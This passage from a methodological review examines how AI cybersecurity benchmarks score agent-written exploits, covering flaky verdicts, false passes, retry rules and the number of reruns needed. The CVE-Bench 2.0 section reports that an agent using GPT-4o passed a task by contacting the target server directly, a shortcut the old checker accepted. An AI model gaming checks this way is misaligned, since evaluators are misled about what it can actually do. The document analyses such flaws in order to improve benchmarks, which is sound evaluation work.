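
A differential check can also be misleading if the patched service fails to start, because the exploit then has no effect, just as it would if the patch worked. The checker may then conclude without evidence that the exploit uses a particular flaw. Zhang and colleagues guard against this when preparing each pair of builds by requiring the reference exploit to succeed on the vulnerable build and fail on the patched one, with the application's health checks still passing.

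### What changed in CVE-Bench 2.0

Version 2.0 of CVE-Bench also corrected verdicts that depended on which programs could reach each other. In three tasks, the agent had to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The old checker tested only whether anything had contacted that server, and the agent's container was on the same Docker network, so the agent could pass by contacting the server directly. An agent using GPT-4o consistently passed one of the harder tasks this way.

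Zhu and colleagues now let only the web application connect to that server. Agents' success rates fell by up to 10% after the change.

A larger drop came from nine tasks that required agents to extract data from a database. The old checker searched the database log for a command that makes a query pause, but the command could appear in a part of the query that the database never ran. The new checker requires data from a particular column, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

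Other fixes concerned the state of the application. Two tasks had counted a failed login as a success, and another had let attackers open the administrator's page without logging in. Three tasks used the same version of LoLLMS, which has several known vulnerabilities, and an agent could solve all three at once, so Zhu and colleagues gave each one different restrictions on which settings an attacker could change.

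The measured drops concern shortcuts. Zhu and colleagues don't report running the same exploits repeatedly before and after the update, so there is no comparable figure for flaky verdicts caused by the start-up race or the timeouts. They are also describing improvements to their own benchmark, so an outside test would be better evidence that the new checkers accept working exploits.

Chen tried one such test on a LoLLMS task. The official solution ran but failed the benchmark's checker, and Chen doesn't give a cause. The task is one of the three that Zhu and colleagues changed for version 2.0, so the solution and the task may have come from different versions. A service that started late or a difference in Chen's setup could also explain the failure.

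One failure isn't enough to estimate how often CVE-Bench rejects working exploits. Testing the other challenges is difficult because, according to Chen, the benchmark includes official solutions for only one of its 40 challenges. Without a reference exploit, when an agent fails, an outsider can't easily tell whether the exploit or the environment is at fault.

Network settings can change a verdict without any change to the application or checker. Some of MobileCybench's split results came from a changed network setting that had opened "a previously restricted probe path", though Zhang and colleagues don't report how many.

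Chen also varied the network settings between cases. Cases with several containers shared a virtual network, while others exposed their ports only to the machine running them. This was a sensible precaution when running attack code, but Chen acknowledges it may have affected artifacts that depend on particular ports.

### Agents and web services in 80 vulnerabilities

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (*LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, 2025) tested how well agents handle these environments. They built and tested containers for 80 vulnerabilities disclosed since 2024. They gave three agents the source code and a description of each flaw, and asked them to set up the application and write a working exploit. Each agent had up to an hour and $5 of model use per attempt, and none could use a web browser.

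The best combination of agent and model, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, reproduced 18 of the 80 vulnerabilities (22.5%) within three attempts. The table shows its results by type. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of vulnerability | Application set up | Vulnerability reproduced within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype pollution, a flaw in JavaScript libraries | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
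| Cross-site request forgery, which misuses a victim's login | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Path traversal, which reaches files outside the permitted folder | 5 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Cross-site scripting, which runs an attacker's code in a victim's browser | 4 of 19 | 3 of 19 |
| Server-side request forgery, which makes a server contact another system | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Remote code execution, which runs an attacker's code on the server | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
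| SQL injection, which inserts commands into a database query | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The agent reproduced 5 of the 8 library flaws (63%) but only 13 of the 72 flaws in running services (18%). A library often needs only its dependencies, while a service may also need a database, a user interface and imported data. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the gap to this extra setup. The agent did almost as well on cross-site request forgery as on the libraries, so the type of flaw matters too, though there were only five such cases.

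In one test, Liu and colleagues gave agents the location of each flaw and the results of the earlier stages, so the agents only had to write the exploit. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote code that ran without errors for 70% of the vulnerabilities, but the code triggered the flaw in only about a fifth. Liu and colleagues attribute many of these failures to login requirements and to the exact conditions and sequence of requests that a service needs.

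One paper tested how logins affected agents' success on its 12 SQL injection flaws, using all nine combinations of agent and model. Agents triggered an average of 50% of the flaws when they were given a login token, 28% when they had to log in themselves, and 3% with no login help. These averages come from the figures in the paper's table. The text gives the drop from the first condition to the second as 33.3%, which doesn't match the table, but every combination did worse when it had to log in itself.

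The success rates are probably lower than current agents would achieve, because the models date from 2025 and the agents had no browser. But the team also excluded projects larger than 30 megabytes, which probably raised the rates by removing some of the services that are hardest to set up.

OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 8 vulnerabilities on a single attempt and 18 within three, so at least 10 failed on one attempt and succeeded on another. The study doesn't show how much of this variation came from the services themselves, because both the exploit and the environment could differ between attempts, as in CVE-Genie's repeated runs. Running the saved exploits in the team's own tested containers would show which ones failed only because of the agent's setup.

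## What unstable verdicts do to a benchmark score

OpenHands did much better on the web vulnerabilities with three attempts than with one, perhaps largely because it could write a new exploit each time. But the score of a fixed set of exploits also depends on how many times the benchmark runs them and how it combines the verdicts.

### One set of exploits, three scores

Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks, and an agent writes exploits for 20 of them. Twelve of these exploits always work, four have a reliability of 0.9, and four have a reliability of 0.3. The agent has nothing that works for the other 20 tasks.

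If the checker runs each exploit once, the expected number of passes is 12 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.3, or 16.8, which is 42.0% of the tasks. Only the eight unreliable exploits vary by chance. Their combined variance is 4 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.21 = 1.2, so the standard deviation is 1.1 tasks, or 2.7 percentage points. If the checker runs each exploit five times instead, it can count the exploit as a pass if any run passes or only if all five do.

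| Scoring rule | Expected score | Standard deviation | Expected score with endless reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One execution | 42.0% | 2.7 points | Not applicable |
| Any pass in five | 48.3% | 1.9 points | 50% |
| Five passes in five | 35.9% | 2.5 points | 30% |

The 42.0% is the average reliability over all 40 tasks, counting tasks with no working exploit as zero, and is the success rate of an attacker who gets one chance at each target. The 48.3% is the success rate of an attacker who gets five chances and loses nothing by failing. With more reruns, this figure rises toward the share of tasks with any working exploit, even one that works once in a thousand tries. The 35.9% is the share of tasks where the exploit works five times in a row. With more reruns, it falls toward the share with an exploit that never fails.

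A fourth rule scores each task by the fraction of its five executions that pass. The expected score stays at 42.0%, and the standard deviation falls to 1.2 points.

The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second agent has 8 exploits that always work and 16 that each work half the time. It scores 40.0% on one execution, slightly below the first agent. It scores 58.8% and is well ahead if at least one of five executions must pass, but scores 21.3% and is well behind if all five must pass.

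Adding tasks reduces the noise but not the effect of the choice of rule. Wang and colleagues argue that small benchmarks can give unstable results, and CyberGym has 1,507 tasks partly for that reason. With the same mix of exploits on 1,507 tasks, the standard deviation of the score from one execution would be 0.4 points, but the scores under the two five-run rules would still differ by 12.4 points.

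In a small benchmark, the choice of tasks usually adds more uncertainty than execution does. If the 40 tasks are a random sample from a larger set, the one-execution score has a standard deviation of about 7.8 points, including execution noise. When two agents attempt the same tasks, some of the uncertainty from task choice cancels in the difference between their scores, because both face the same easy and hard tasks, but the execution noise doesn't cancel. If execution noise gives each agent's score a standard deviation of 2.7 points, it gives the difference a standard deviation of 3.9 points.

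### False passes in a differential check

Besides working exploits, a differential check can pass a PoC unrelated to the intended bug. Suppose runs are independent and such a PoC has the same probability q of crashing either build, vulnerable or patched. To pass, it must crash the vulnerable build, which has probability q, and then not crash the patched one, which has probability 1 − q, so the check accepts it with probability q(1 − q). This probability is highest, at 25%, when q is one half.

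Running each build several times and counting any crash doesn't lower this maximum. With n runs per build, the probability of at least one crash on a build is Q = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, and the check accepts the PoC with probability Q(1 − Q). This still peaks at 25% when Q is one half, but at a smaller q, about 13% for five runs per build and 3.4% for twenty.

A better design runs the vulnerable build once and requires many clean runs on the patched build. With 20 clean runs, the probability of a false pass is q(1 − q)²⁰, which peaks at about 1.8% when q is 1/21.

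| Chance of an unrelated crash per run (q) | One run on each build | Five runs on each build, any crash counts | One vulnerable run, 20 clean patched runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 4.7% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 1.8% |
| 13% | 11.3% | 25.0% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 22.0% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 3.0% | Almost 0% |

Running each build five times makes a false pass less likely for a crash that happens half the time, but more likely for a crash that happens on 20% of runs or fewer.

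Requiring 20 clean runs on the patched build can also reject valid PoCs. If that build crashes by itself on 1% of runs, for example because of a faulty sanitizer, a perfectly reliable PoC fails the check 18% of the time. At 20%, the rate in the earlier hypothetical sanitizer failure, it would fail almost 99% of the time. The environment therefore has to be sound before a strict check can work. Running the PoC only once on the vulnerable build is still a problem too, because a genuine PoC that triggers the bug on 30% of runs would be rejected 70% of the time.

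The calculation also assumes that the unrelated crash is equally likely on both builds. A patch can shift the program's memory layout, so an unrelated bug might always crash the vulnerable build and never crash the patched one. The check would then accept the wrong PoC no matter how many runs it used. SEC-bench's stricter check of the error's type and location would catch many such cases.

When the task is to write a patch, a failed exploit counts in the agent's favour. SEC-bench (Lee et al.) scores a patch by compiling the patched code and running the original PoC on it. The patch passes if the sanitizer no longer reports the vulnerability. If the PoC triggers the bug only 90% of the time, a patch that fixes nothing passes 10% of the time. For patches, rerunning the PoC and failing the patch on any crash makes the check stricter. With five runs, a patch that fixes nothing passes about once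 in 100,000 tries.

### Submitting again after a failure

Many benchmarks let an agent submit, see the result and submit again. This gives an unreliable exploit more chances to work, and a useless submission more chances to pass by mistake.

Suppose the agent with 20 working exploits submits something useless on each of the other 20 tasks, and the checker wrongly accepts a useless submission 2% of the time. With one submission per task, these errors add one percentage point to the agent's score. With ten independent submissions per task and any pass counting, the working exploits contribute 49.7 percentage points and the errors contribute 9.1. The agent scores about 59%, even though it has a working exploit for only half the tasks.

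CyberGym's submission script gives this kind of feedback, and the instructions tell general-purpose agents to stop once they get a crash. Such an agent therefore keeps the first PoC that crashes the program, even if it did so by luck. Wang and colleagues use the patched build only when they score the PoC.

The effect depends on whether the checker reuses the crash the agent saw or runs the vulnerable build again. Suppose an agent submits an unrelated PoC up to 20 times, with a 5% chance of a crash each time. The agent has a 64% chance of seeing a crash. If the checker accepts that crash and runs only the patched build, the PoC passes 61% of the time. If the checker runs both builds again and ignores the earlier result, the PoC passes less than 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues score PoCs on both builds but don't specify whether the vulnerable build gets a fresh run after the agent's last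 submission.

Feedback from a failed attempt can also help an agent, so a higher score after a second attempt isn't necessarily luck. *CyberGym-E2E* gave agents a second attempt at the tasks they had failed, along with a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of why it failed. The success rate rose from 34.1% to 41.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 10.6% to 15.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper attributes the gains to the feedback, saying that tasks that fail once "overwhelmingly fail again" without it, but gives no figures for retries without feedback.

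Those figures matter because the gains are small compared with the number of failures. The second attempt succeeded on about 11% of the tasks Opus had failed and 5% of those Sonnet had failed. When Pu and colleagues reran their kernelCTF bugs without any feedback, 16% of the first run's failures succeeded the second time, though a third try added only one more. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the rerun shows that plain retries can produce gains of this size. Retrying half of the failed tasks without feedback would have shown whether the feedback caused the gains.

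### How three benchmarks count attempts

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 40 vulnerabilities from 25 software projects. Each vulnerability had earned someone a bug bounty, a payment for reporting a flaw. Agents have to find a vulnerability (Detect), exploit one from a description (Exploit) or fix it (Patch). The success rates allow up to three attempts per task, with one submission per attempt. The best rates were 12.5% on Detect, 67.5% on Exploit and 90% on Patch. Three setups produced these results, and two of them tied on Patch.

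An exploit task with a 30% chance of success per attempt has a 66% chance of success within three attempts. The published rates count success within three attempts, so they can't be compared with those from a benchmark that allows only one. The main text reports no confidence intervals, first-attempt success rates, or reruns of the agents' submitted exploits.

With 40 tasks, one verdict changes an agent's score by 2.5 percentage points, and five of the eight agents solved only one or two Detect tasks. Zhang and colleagues also add up the bounties for the tasks an agent solves, so a verdict's effect on that total depends on the task's bounty. Two agents solved one Detect task each, but one earned $125 and the other $1,080. Bounties in the benchmark range from $10 to $30,485, so one unstable verdict could change an agent's total more than all its other results combined.

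SEC-bench has 200 vulnerabilities, and its best agents solved 18.0% of the PoC tasks and 34.0% of the patching tasks. Lee and colleagues define a successful PoC without specifying a number of runs, so a PoC that works only half the time can earn full credit. Even without execution noise, treating the 200 tasks as a random sample gives the 18.0% a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points.

In CyberGym, each agent gets one run per task and can submit repeatedly within it, usually with a limit of 100 steps. Wang and colleagues publish one success rate for each combination of agent and model, and they report no repeated agent runs and no reruns of the agents' PoCs. A full evaluation cost about $3,000 in model fees, which is a good reason not to repeat it often, but rerunning the saved PoCs would have needed no model calls.

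The missing repeats affect one of their conclusions. They ran four agents with the same model, GPT-4.1, and at least one agent succeeded on 18.4% of the tasks, nearly double the best agent's own rate. They take this as evidence that the agents have complementary abilities. But counting a task as solved if any of four runs succeeds would raise the score even if all four used the same agent.

On KEX-bench, one agent with unchanged settings solved an average of 41% of the Linux tasks per run, but 84% at least once in five runs. KEX-bench is much smaller than CyberGym and has different tasks, so this result doesn't show that CyberGym's four agents have the same strengths. Running one agent four times on CyberGym would show how much of the gain from combining the four agents' results comes from using different agents.

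### Scores from different months

A score can look trustworthy across repeated runs even when environment drift has made it useless for comparison. Suppose the agent with 20 exploits scores 42.0% in January. By June, rebuilt images have lost the vulnerability in four tasks that its fully reliable exploits used to solve. The same exploits now score 32.0%, with the same standard deviation of 2.7 points. Someone who repeats the June test ten times will get consistent results and see no sign of a problem.

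Now suppose a new agent scores 36.0% in June, lower than the old agent's score in January. No agent can solve the four broken tasks any more, and on the other 36 the new agent scores 40.0% and the old one 35.6%. The published scores therefore put the two agents in the wrong order. Rerunning the old agent's saved exploits in June, or comparing only the tasks whose reference exploits still work, would correct the ranking.

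Deliberate corrections to a benchmark can also change its scores. Wang and colleagues found 18 CyberGym tasks where the original patch hadn't fully fixed the bug, and replaced the patched build with a later version that had. A PoC that triggered the remaining part of the bug used to fail because it crashed both the vulnerable and patched builds, but could pass after the replacement. The correction affects at most 1.2% of the tasks, so it matters only for close comparisons, but reported scores should still include the benchmark version.

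CyberGym-E2E changed more, growing from 615 tasks in its first results to 920 in the results for newer models. Opus 4.5 found and fixed a vulnerability in 19.2% of the first set, and Opus 4.6 did so in 37.9% of the larger one. The newer model is probably better, but some of the increase could come from the added tasks. Publishing Opus 4.6's score on the original 615 tasks would separate the two effects.

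The amount of work a model can do within a fixed budget can also change. Both results had limits of $10 and 90 minutes per task. Without the cost limit, Opus 4.6 scored 62.6%, so a price cut alone could raise its score considerably. Opus 4.5 without a cost limit scored 13.9% within 30 minutes and 34.1% within 90, so slower servers at the model provider could lower a score even if the model, tasks and exploits stayed the same.

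Published comparisons often mix scores obtained under different conditions. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training AI models for security work, compares models on the full CyberGym benchmark. The scores for closed models come from their developers, while the team tested open models and its own models in a common setup. That setup had no fixed limit on turns, whereas the original CyberGym experiments allowed 100 steps, and it ran up to 32 tasks at once on each machine. Scores from the common setup are reasonably comparable with each other. A gap of a few points between one of them and a developer's score could come from differences in the agent software, the limits, the load on the machine or the benchmark version.

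### When the agent may report any bug

In open-ended detection, an agent gets a program and may report any vulnerability it finds. This is closer to real security research, but failures are harder to interpret, because no reference exploit exists for a bug that only the agent has reported. If the agent's PoC does nothing, the bug may not exist, the PoC may be wrong, or the environment may lack something needed to trigger the bug.

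A reference exploit for another bug in the same program can show that the program starts and that the sanitizer works, but not that the agent's bug can still occur. For example, CyberGym-E2E moved old programs to a newer operating system because current agent software wouldn't run on the old one. It confirmed that each reference PoC still crashed the vulnerable version and not the patched one. Other bugs in the same program could have disappeared in the move without affecting this test.

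False passes are also harder to prevent, because an unknown bug has no official patch to compare against. The first stage of CyberGym-E2E's open-ended test accepts any PoC that crashes the program, so a useless PoC that crashes it by chance with probability q passes with probability q, instead of the q(1 − q) of a differential check. In the second stage, the agent must write a patch that stops the crash. This is a form of differential check, but the agent supplies both the PoC and the patch. An unstable PoC with a patch that does nothing passes both stages with probability q(1 − q), which can be as high as 25%. The third stage runs the program's ordinary tests, which a patch that does nothing will normally pass.

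The final stage runs the reference PoC on the agent's patched program to check whether the agent fixed the known bug. GPT-5.4 passed the first three stages on 65.9% of the 920 tasks, but all four on only 22.2%. The team attributes the gap to agents finding other bugs, which it counts as valid successes. Some of the gap could also come from narrow patches that block the agent's PoC but not the reference one, or from unstable crashes. Rerunning the agents' PoCs on the unpatched programs would show how many crashes are unstable.

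In BountyBench, an exploit passes the Detect task if it works on the current version and fails on at least one version with the official patch for a known vulnerability applied. Suppose an agent finds a real flaw that isn't on the list of known vulnerabilities, and none of the patches affect it. If its exploit always works, it also works on every patched version, so the check rejects it. If the exploit has reliability R and there are k patched versions, the check accepts it with probability R(1 − Rᵏ). For R = 0.9, that is 9% with one patched version and 24% with three. The unreliable exploit is therefore more likely to pass than one that always works, but only because it can fail by chance on a patched version.

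This probably affects few results, because BountyBench averages fewer than two known vulnerabilities per project and the team reviewed the agents' runs by hand. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the check covers only vulnerabilities they have added to the benchmark. An agent can also pass Detect by breaking a runtime invariant, such as the server still responding or the data being intact. This can reward an agent for finding a real but unlisted flaw, though an accidental server failure could look the same. To reduce that risk, the team ran each invariant several times and fixed or removed the flaky ones.

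Tests on current software lack even a list of known bugs. Wang and colleagues had agents search the latest versions of 431 projects, which contained 1,748 programs to test. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes and GPT-5 produced 56. The team manually confirmed 7 distinct new vulnerabilities from GPT-4.1's crashes and 22 from GPT-5's, which is solid evidence of what the agents can do. The programs without a crash are much weaker evidence of the agents' limits, because nobody knows how many contained a bug that an agent could have found, or how many sound PoCs failed on the scored run.

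## How many reruns, and what counts as a working exploit

A sound PoC can fail one run and pass the next, so running each submission several times gives a fairer result than scoring a single run. The benchmark's designers then have to decide how to score mixed results. If an exploit reads the protected file in two runs out of ten, some researchers might call it working and others unfinished.

### One success or a minimum rate

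One standard accepts any exploit that succeeds at least once under a checker that is hard to fool. The argument for it is that a single captured flag proves the flaw is exploitable, so the program's owner has to fix it even if the next ten runs fail. Attackers can often try again or move on to another machine, so an exploit that works 1% of the time would be expected to compromise 5 machines out of 500. An unreliable exploit can also be made reliable later, as happened with some of the exploits that the agent in *Aftershock* reworked.

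Zeng and colleagues say that earlier research on kernel bugs used this standard, because it accepted a test case that works with any probability above zero as proof of exploitability. They argue that this ignores how likely an attack is to succeed. They also warn that overworked developers may postpone fixing bugs that seem very unreliable to trigger, which gives skilled attackers time to use them. This warning partly supports both standards. A strict definition of "working" would put more bugs among those that developers postpone, but a reliable exploit is the best way to persuade developers that a bug is serious.

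The main objection to accepting any success rate above zero is that almost anything would qualify, including a program that guesses a 28-bit address and needs most of a year to succeed. A single success is also weak evidence if the checker makes mistakes. If an exploit passes once in 100 runs and the checker wrongly passes 1% of useless submissions, the pass is very little evidence that the exploit works. Checking for a random flag largely avoids this problem, but checking for a crash doesn't.

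The other standard requires a minimum success rate, such as 90%. Many failed attacks crash the target, which can alert its owner and end the attacker's access. An attacker with one chance at a particular machine therefore has little use for an exploit that works 1% of the time. Anyone trying to confirm that exploit would also need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, whereas two runs give a 99% chance for an exploit that works 90% of the time.

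But any minimum success rate is somewhat arbitrary, and the rate depends on the machine as well as the exploit. Some of the kernel exploits that Zeng and colleagues tested would meet a 90% minimum on an idle machine but fall far below it on a busy one. A minimum can also hide important progress. If an agent goes from producing no exploits to producing twenty that each work half the time, its score under a 90% rule would probably stay close to zero.

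One verified success is the right standard for a benchmark that measures whether an agent can prove that a flaw is dangerous. The success rate matters if the benchmark instead measures how much damage the agent's exploits could do without further changes. A benchmark can serve both purposes by reporting the number of tasks with at least one verified success and how many times each of those exploits passed in a stated number of fresh runs.

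Pu and colleagues report single-pass and repeated-run rates for kernel bugs, but both count agent runs rather than reruns of a finished PoC.

The pass that qualifies an exploit shouldn't count towards its estimated reliability. If an exploit with a reliability of 0.1 qualifies by passing once and then gets nine more runs, its expected record is 1.9 passes in ten, nearly double its true rate. Estimating reliability only from ten new runs after the qualifying pass would avoid this.

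### What ten runs can show

Ten straight passes are not conclusive, because an exploit with a reliability of 0.8 achieves them about 11% of the time. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible reliabilities, calculated by a method that includes the true value in at least 95% of repeated experiments. For ten passes in ten runs, the lower limit is the reliability R at which ten straight passes would have a 2.5% chance. Solving R¹⁰ = 0.025 gives about 0.69.

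| Passes | 95% interval for reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 9 of 10 | 55% to 99.7% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 10 of 100 | 5% to 18% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |
| 100 of 100 | 96% to 100% |

These are exact binomial intervals. The Wilson interval, a common approximation, starts at 72% for ten passes in ten.

In *Aftershock*'s ten-trial test, the two least reliable exploits passed once and three times. The intervals for their pass rates overlap between 7% and 45%. Intervals can overlap even when a difference is clear, but a direct comparison also shows no clear difference. If the two exploits were equally reliable and passed four of their 20 trials between them, a split at least as uneven as three to one would happen 58% of the time. With 10 and 30 passes in 100 trials each, the difference would be clear.

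Ten runs per exploit can still give a precise estimate of the average success rate across many exploits. *Aftershock*'s 17 exploits passed 84% of 170 trials, with a standard error from random variation between trials of at most about 2.8 percentage points. That average applies only to those 17 exploits, and a different set of bugs could have a quite different one.

Rare outcomes take many more runs to observe than common ones. If an outcome has probability p on each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The formula applies both to a rare failure of a reliable exploit and to a rare success of an unreliable one.

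| Chance per run | Seen within 10 runs | Within 100 runs | Within 1,000 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 5 |
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 2,995 |

A claim that an exploit "never fails" needs to include the number of runs. After 29 straight passes, a failure rate of 10% or more is unlikely, but a rate of 1% would not be surprising.

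Precise reliability estimates can take days of computing. In *K(H)eaps*, SEFCOM's published code and data for the study by Zeng and colleagues, the 5,000 runs for one vulnerability take four to six days on a machine with 48 processor cores. At 50% reliability, that many runs give a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.4 percentage points. Studies that compare similar techniques may need this precision, but a benchmark that only has to separate mostly reliable exploits from mostly unreliable ones can use far fewer runs.

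### Stopping once the answer is clear

A sequential test saves runs by checking after each one whether there is enough evidence to stop. The standard method, the sequential probability ratio test, compares two possible success rates. For example, a benchmark might be designed to accept exploits that work 90% of the time and reject those that work 50% of the time, with at most about a 5% chance of error in each case.

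The test tracks how many times more likely the results so far would be at a 90% success rate than at a 50% one. This ratio starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The checker accepts the exploit if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, rejects it if the ratio falls to 1/19 (about 0.053), and otherwise runs it again.

Five straight passes give a ratio of 18.9, just short of the limit. A sixth raises it to 34, which is enough to accept. Two straight failures bring the ratio down to 0.04, which is enough to reject. Mixed results take longer because each failure cancels almost three passes.

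| Failures so far | Accept when passes reach | Reject if passes are no more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | No rejection yet |
| 1 | 8 | No rejection yet |
| 2 | 11 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 |

The sequential test takes about nine runs on average for an exploit that works 90% of the time, and between six and seven for one that works 50% of the time. A test with a fixed number of runs needs 13 to keep both error rates below 5%, and it accepts an exploit that succeeds in at least ten of them. The sequential test's actual error rates are nearer 3% because the ratio usually overshoots its limits.

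The test is less useful for exploits whose reliability falls between the two chosen values. It accepts about two in five exploits that work 70% of the time, after about a dozen runs on average. It also gives a poor estimate of how reliable an accepted exploit is, since six passes in six runs give an exact confidence interval of 54% to 100%. A benchmark that publishes success rates should use a fixed number of runs.

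All of these calculations assume that runs are independent and have the same chance of success, which may not be true of reruns within one boot. Suppose an exploit always works after half of all reboots and never works after the other half. A sequential test done within one boot would accept it half the time, while the calculation gives about 3%.

### The 90% and 70% rules in kernelCTF

Google's kernelCTF programme rewards both successful exploitation and reliability. When its main target ran Linux 6.1, Google treated a captured flag as proof of exploitation and paid a base reward of $21,337. It added $10,000 if the exploit captured the flag in at least 90% of runs. An automated workflow reran the exploit and reported the success rate. Google also asked researchers how stable their exploits had been in their own tests.

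The bonus excluded exploits that needed Google to supply the kernel's randomised base address. An exploit can look very reliable if someone else handles its least certain step, so a benchmark that gives agents this address should report reliability as conditional on that help.

Exploits against a separate target with experimental defences had to be at least 70% reliable to qualify. This was because one of the defences used randomness to make the memory allocator's behaviour less predictable. An exploit that did nothing to overcome that defence could still succeed occasionally, so a single success wasn't enough to show a bypass. This is a strong argument for requiring a minimum success rate whenever a benchmark measures attacks on a probabilistic defence.

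The rules didn't specify how many runs the 90% figure required, and they allowed "a sane amount of re-runs if needed". Some of these reruns may have been meant for infrastructure faults. If researchers could also repeat a disappointing measurement, the requirement would be easier to meet than it looks. The table shows the effect for a hypothetical batch of ten runs, at least nine of which must pass.

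| True reliability | Qualifies on one batch | Qualifies on the best of three batches |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15% | 38% |
| 80% | 38% | 76% |
| 90% | 74% | 98% |

If the standard is 9 passes in a batch of 10 runs, an exploit that works 90% of the time will fail a batch about a quarter of the time, which is a reason to allow retries. But accepting an exploit that passes any one of three batches would let through most exploits that work only 80% of the time. Pooling all 30 runs or using one larger batch would treat borderline exploits more consistently. With 100 runs, an exploit that works 80% of the time would reach 90 passes less than 1% of the time.

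### How syzbot reruns its reproducers

Syzbot, the automated system that searches the Linux kernel for crashes, reruns PoCs (called reproducers in syzbot) to find the code change behind a bug. It uses bisection, a binary search through kernel versions. According to Google's documentation, syzbot runs the reproducer ten times on each version it tests and marks the version as bad if the kernel crashes in any run.

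This any-crash rule suits the question of whether a version is vulnerable, because a version that crashes even once from the right bug contains that bug. Ten runs will usually produce at least one crash if the reproducer is fairly reliable. On a vulnerable version, a reproducer that works 30% of the time fails all ten runs about 2.8% of the time, and one that works 10% of the time fails all ten about 35% of the time.

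The errors build up because a binary search can't recover from a wrong result. Searching about 1,000 changes takes ten steps. If five of those steps land on vulnerable versions and each version is tested ten times, an exploit that succeeds in 30% of runs will mislead the search about 13% of the time. An exploit that succeeds in 10% of runs will mislead it about 88% of the time.

Bulwahn (2020), in *Syzkaller Bisection Sanity Checking (extend noop change detection)*, described two opposite errors in syzbot's bisection search to its developers. If the intended bug doesn't appear before the time limit, the search has to treat the version as free of it, so it can miss a bug that is present. The search also counted any kernel crash as the intended bug, so an unrelated crash could make it mark a fixed version as bad. Extra runs make the first error less likely and the second more likely. If each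 run has a 1% chance of an unrelated crash, ten runs would wrongly mark a fixed version as bad almost 10% of the time.

*Syzbot* (2023), a Linux Plumbers Conference slide deck, describes changes that syzbot had by 2023 to address both problems. Syzbot estimated how much error had accumulated during a search and applied a threshold to that estimate. It also ignored unrelated crashes and dropped unnecessary instrumentation, though according to the slides this was not a complete fix. A threshold on accumulated error is more sensible than a fixed ten runs because it adapts to each reproducer. An exploit checker could similarly estimate reliability first, then choose the number of runs.

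Syzbot also retests each reproducer every 100 days and revokes it if it no longer triggers the bug, according to *Making syzbot reports more developer friendly* (Linux Plumbers Conference). It closes the bug automatically if no valid reproducer remains and the crash has stopped occurring. This had closed more than 60 old bugs since late August 2022. Requiring that the crash has stopped is a useful safeguard, since an unreliable reproducer can fail a retest by chance. With a single run per retest, a reproducer that triggers the bug 30% of the time would be revoked 70% of the time even though the bug was still there.

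In the same slides, only about 60% of reruns under strace, a tool that records a program's requests to the kernel, produced a crash with the same title as the original. Some of the other runs might have failed without strace too, but recording a run can change its timing. Runs with extra logging therefore shouldn't count towards an exploit's normal reliability unless someone has checked that the logging doesn't affect the results.

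A run that doesn't crash takes longer than one that does. In a note on how syzbot builds reproducers, Google estimates that a test without a crash takes about ten minutes, while setting up a virtual machine usually takes less than five. If set-up happens in parallel, ten crash-free runs on one machine take about an hour and forty minutes, and 299 take about 50 hours. If any crash counts as success, testing can stop at the first one, so a reliable reproducer takes little time to test on a vulnerable version. Most of the testing time goes to fixed versions and unreliable reproducers.

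The rules and experiments compare as follows.

| Use | Runs | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| kernelCTF base reward | At least one success | A captured flag |
| kernelCTF stability bonus | Not specified | 90% of runs steal the flag |
| kernelCTF experimental defences | Not specified | At least 70% of runs steal the flag |
| Syzbot bisection, documented rule | 10 per kernel version | One crash marks the version as bad |
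| KEX-bench checker test | 3 per submission | Every verdict should be correct |
| *Aftershock* reliability trials | 10 per exploit | Number of passes |
| Kernel exploit study by Zeng and colleagues | 5,000 per exploit and load level | Success rate |

These numbers serve different purposes. Ten runs can find a bug that appears half the time, but they can't show that an exploit meets a 90% success standard, because even if all ten succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 69%.

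### Ten thousand runs of the same tests

Researchers who study ordinary flaky tests have often used far more reruns. In *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025) studied the core library of Qiskit, a toolkit for programming quantum computers. They ran the full test suite on ordinary processors 10,000 times for each of 23 releases, which took about 70 years of processor time.

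Only 62 of 27,026 distinct tests were flaky. Their median failure rate was 0.09%, and 34 of them failed on 0.1% of runs or fewer. A test with the median rate has less than a 1% chance of failing at least once in ten reruns, and about a 40% chance of never failing in 1,000. But three tests failed on at least 99% of runs, so they would have looked completely broken after a few reruns.

The rarest failures are hard to confirm even after 10,000 runs. A test that fails once in 10,000 runs could have a true failure rate as low as 0.0018%, the lower end of its 95% Wilson interval. Kim and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, it would take about 169,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing another failure.

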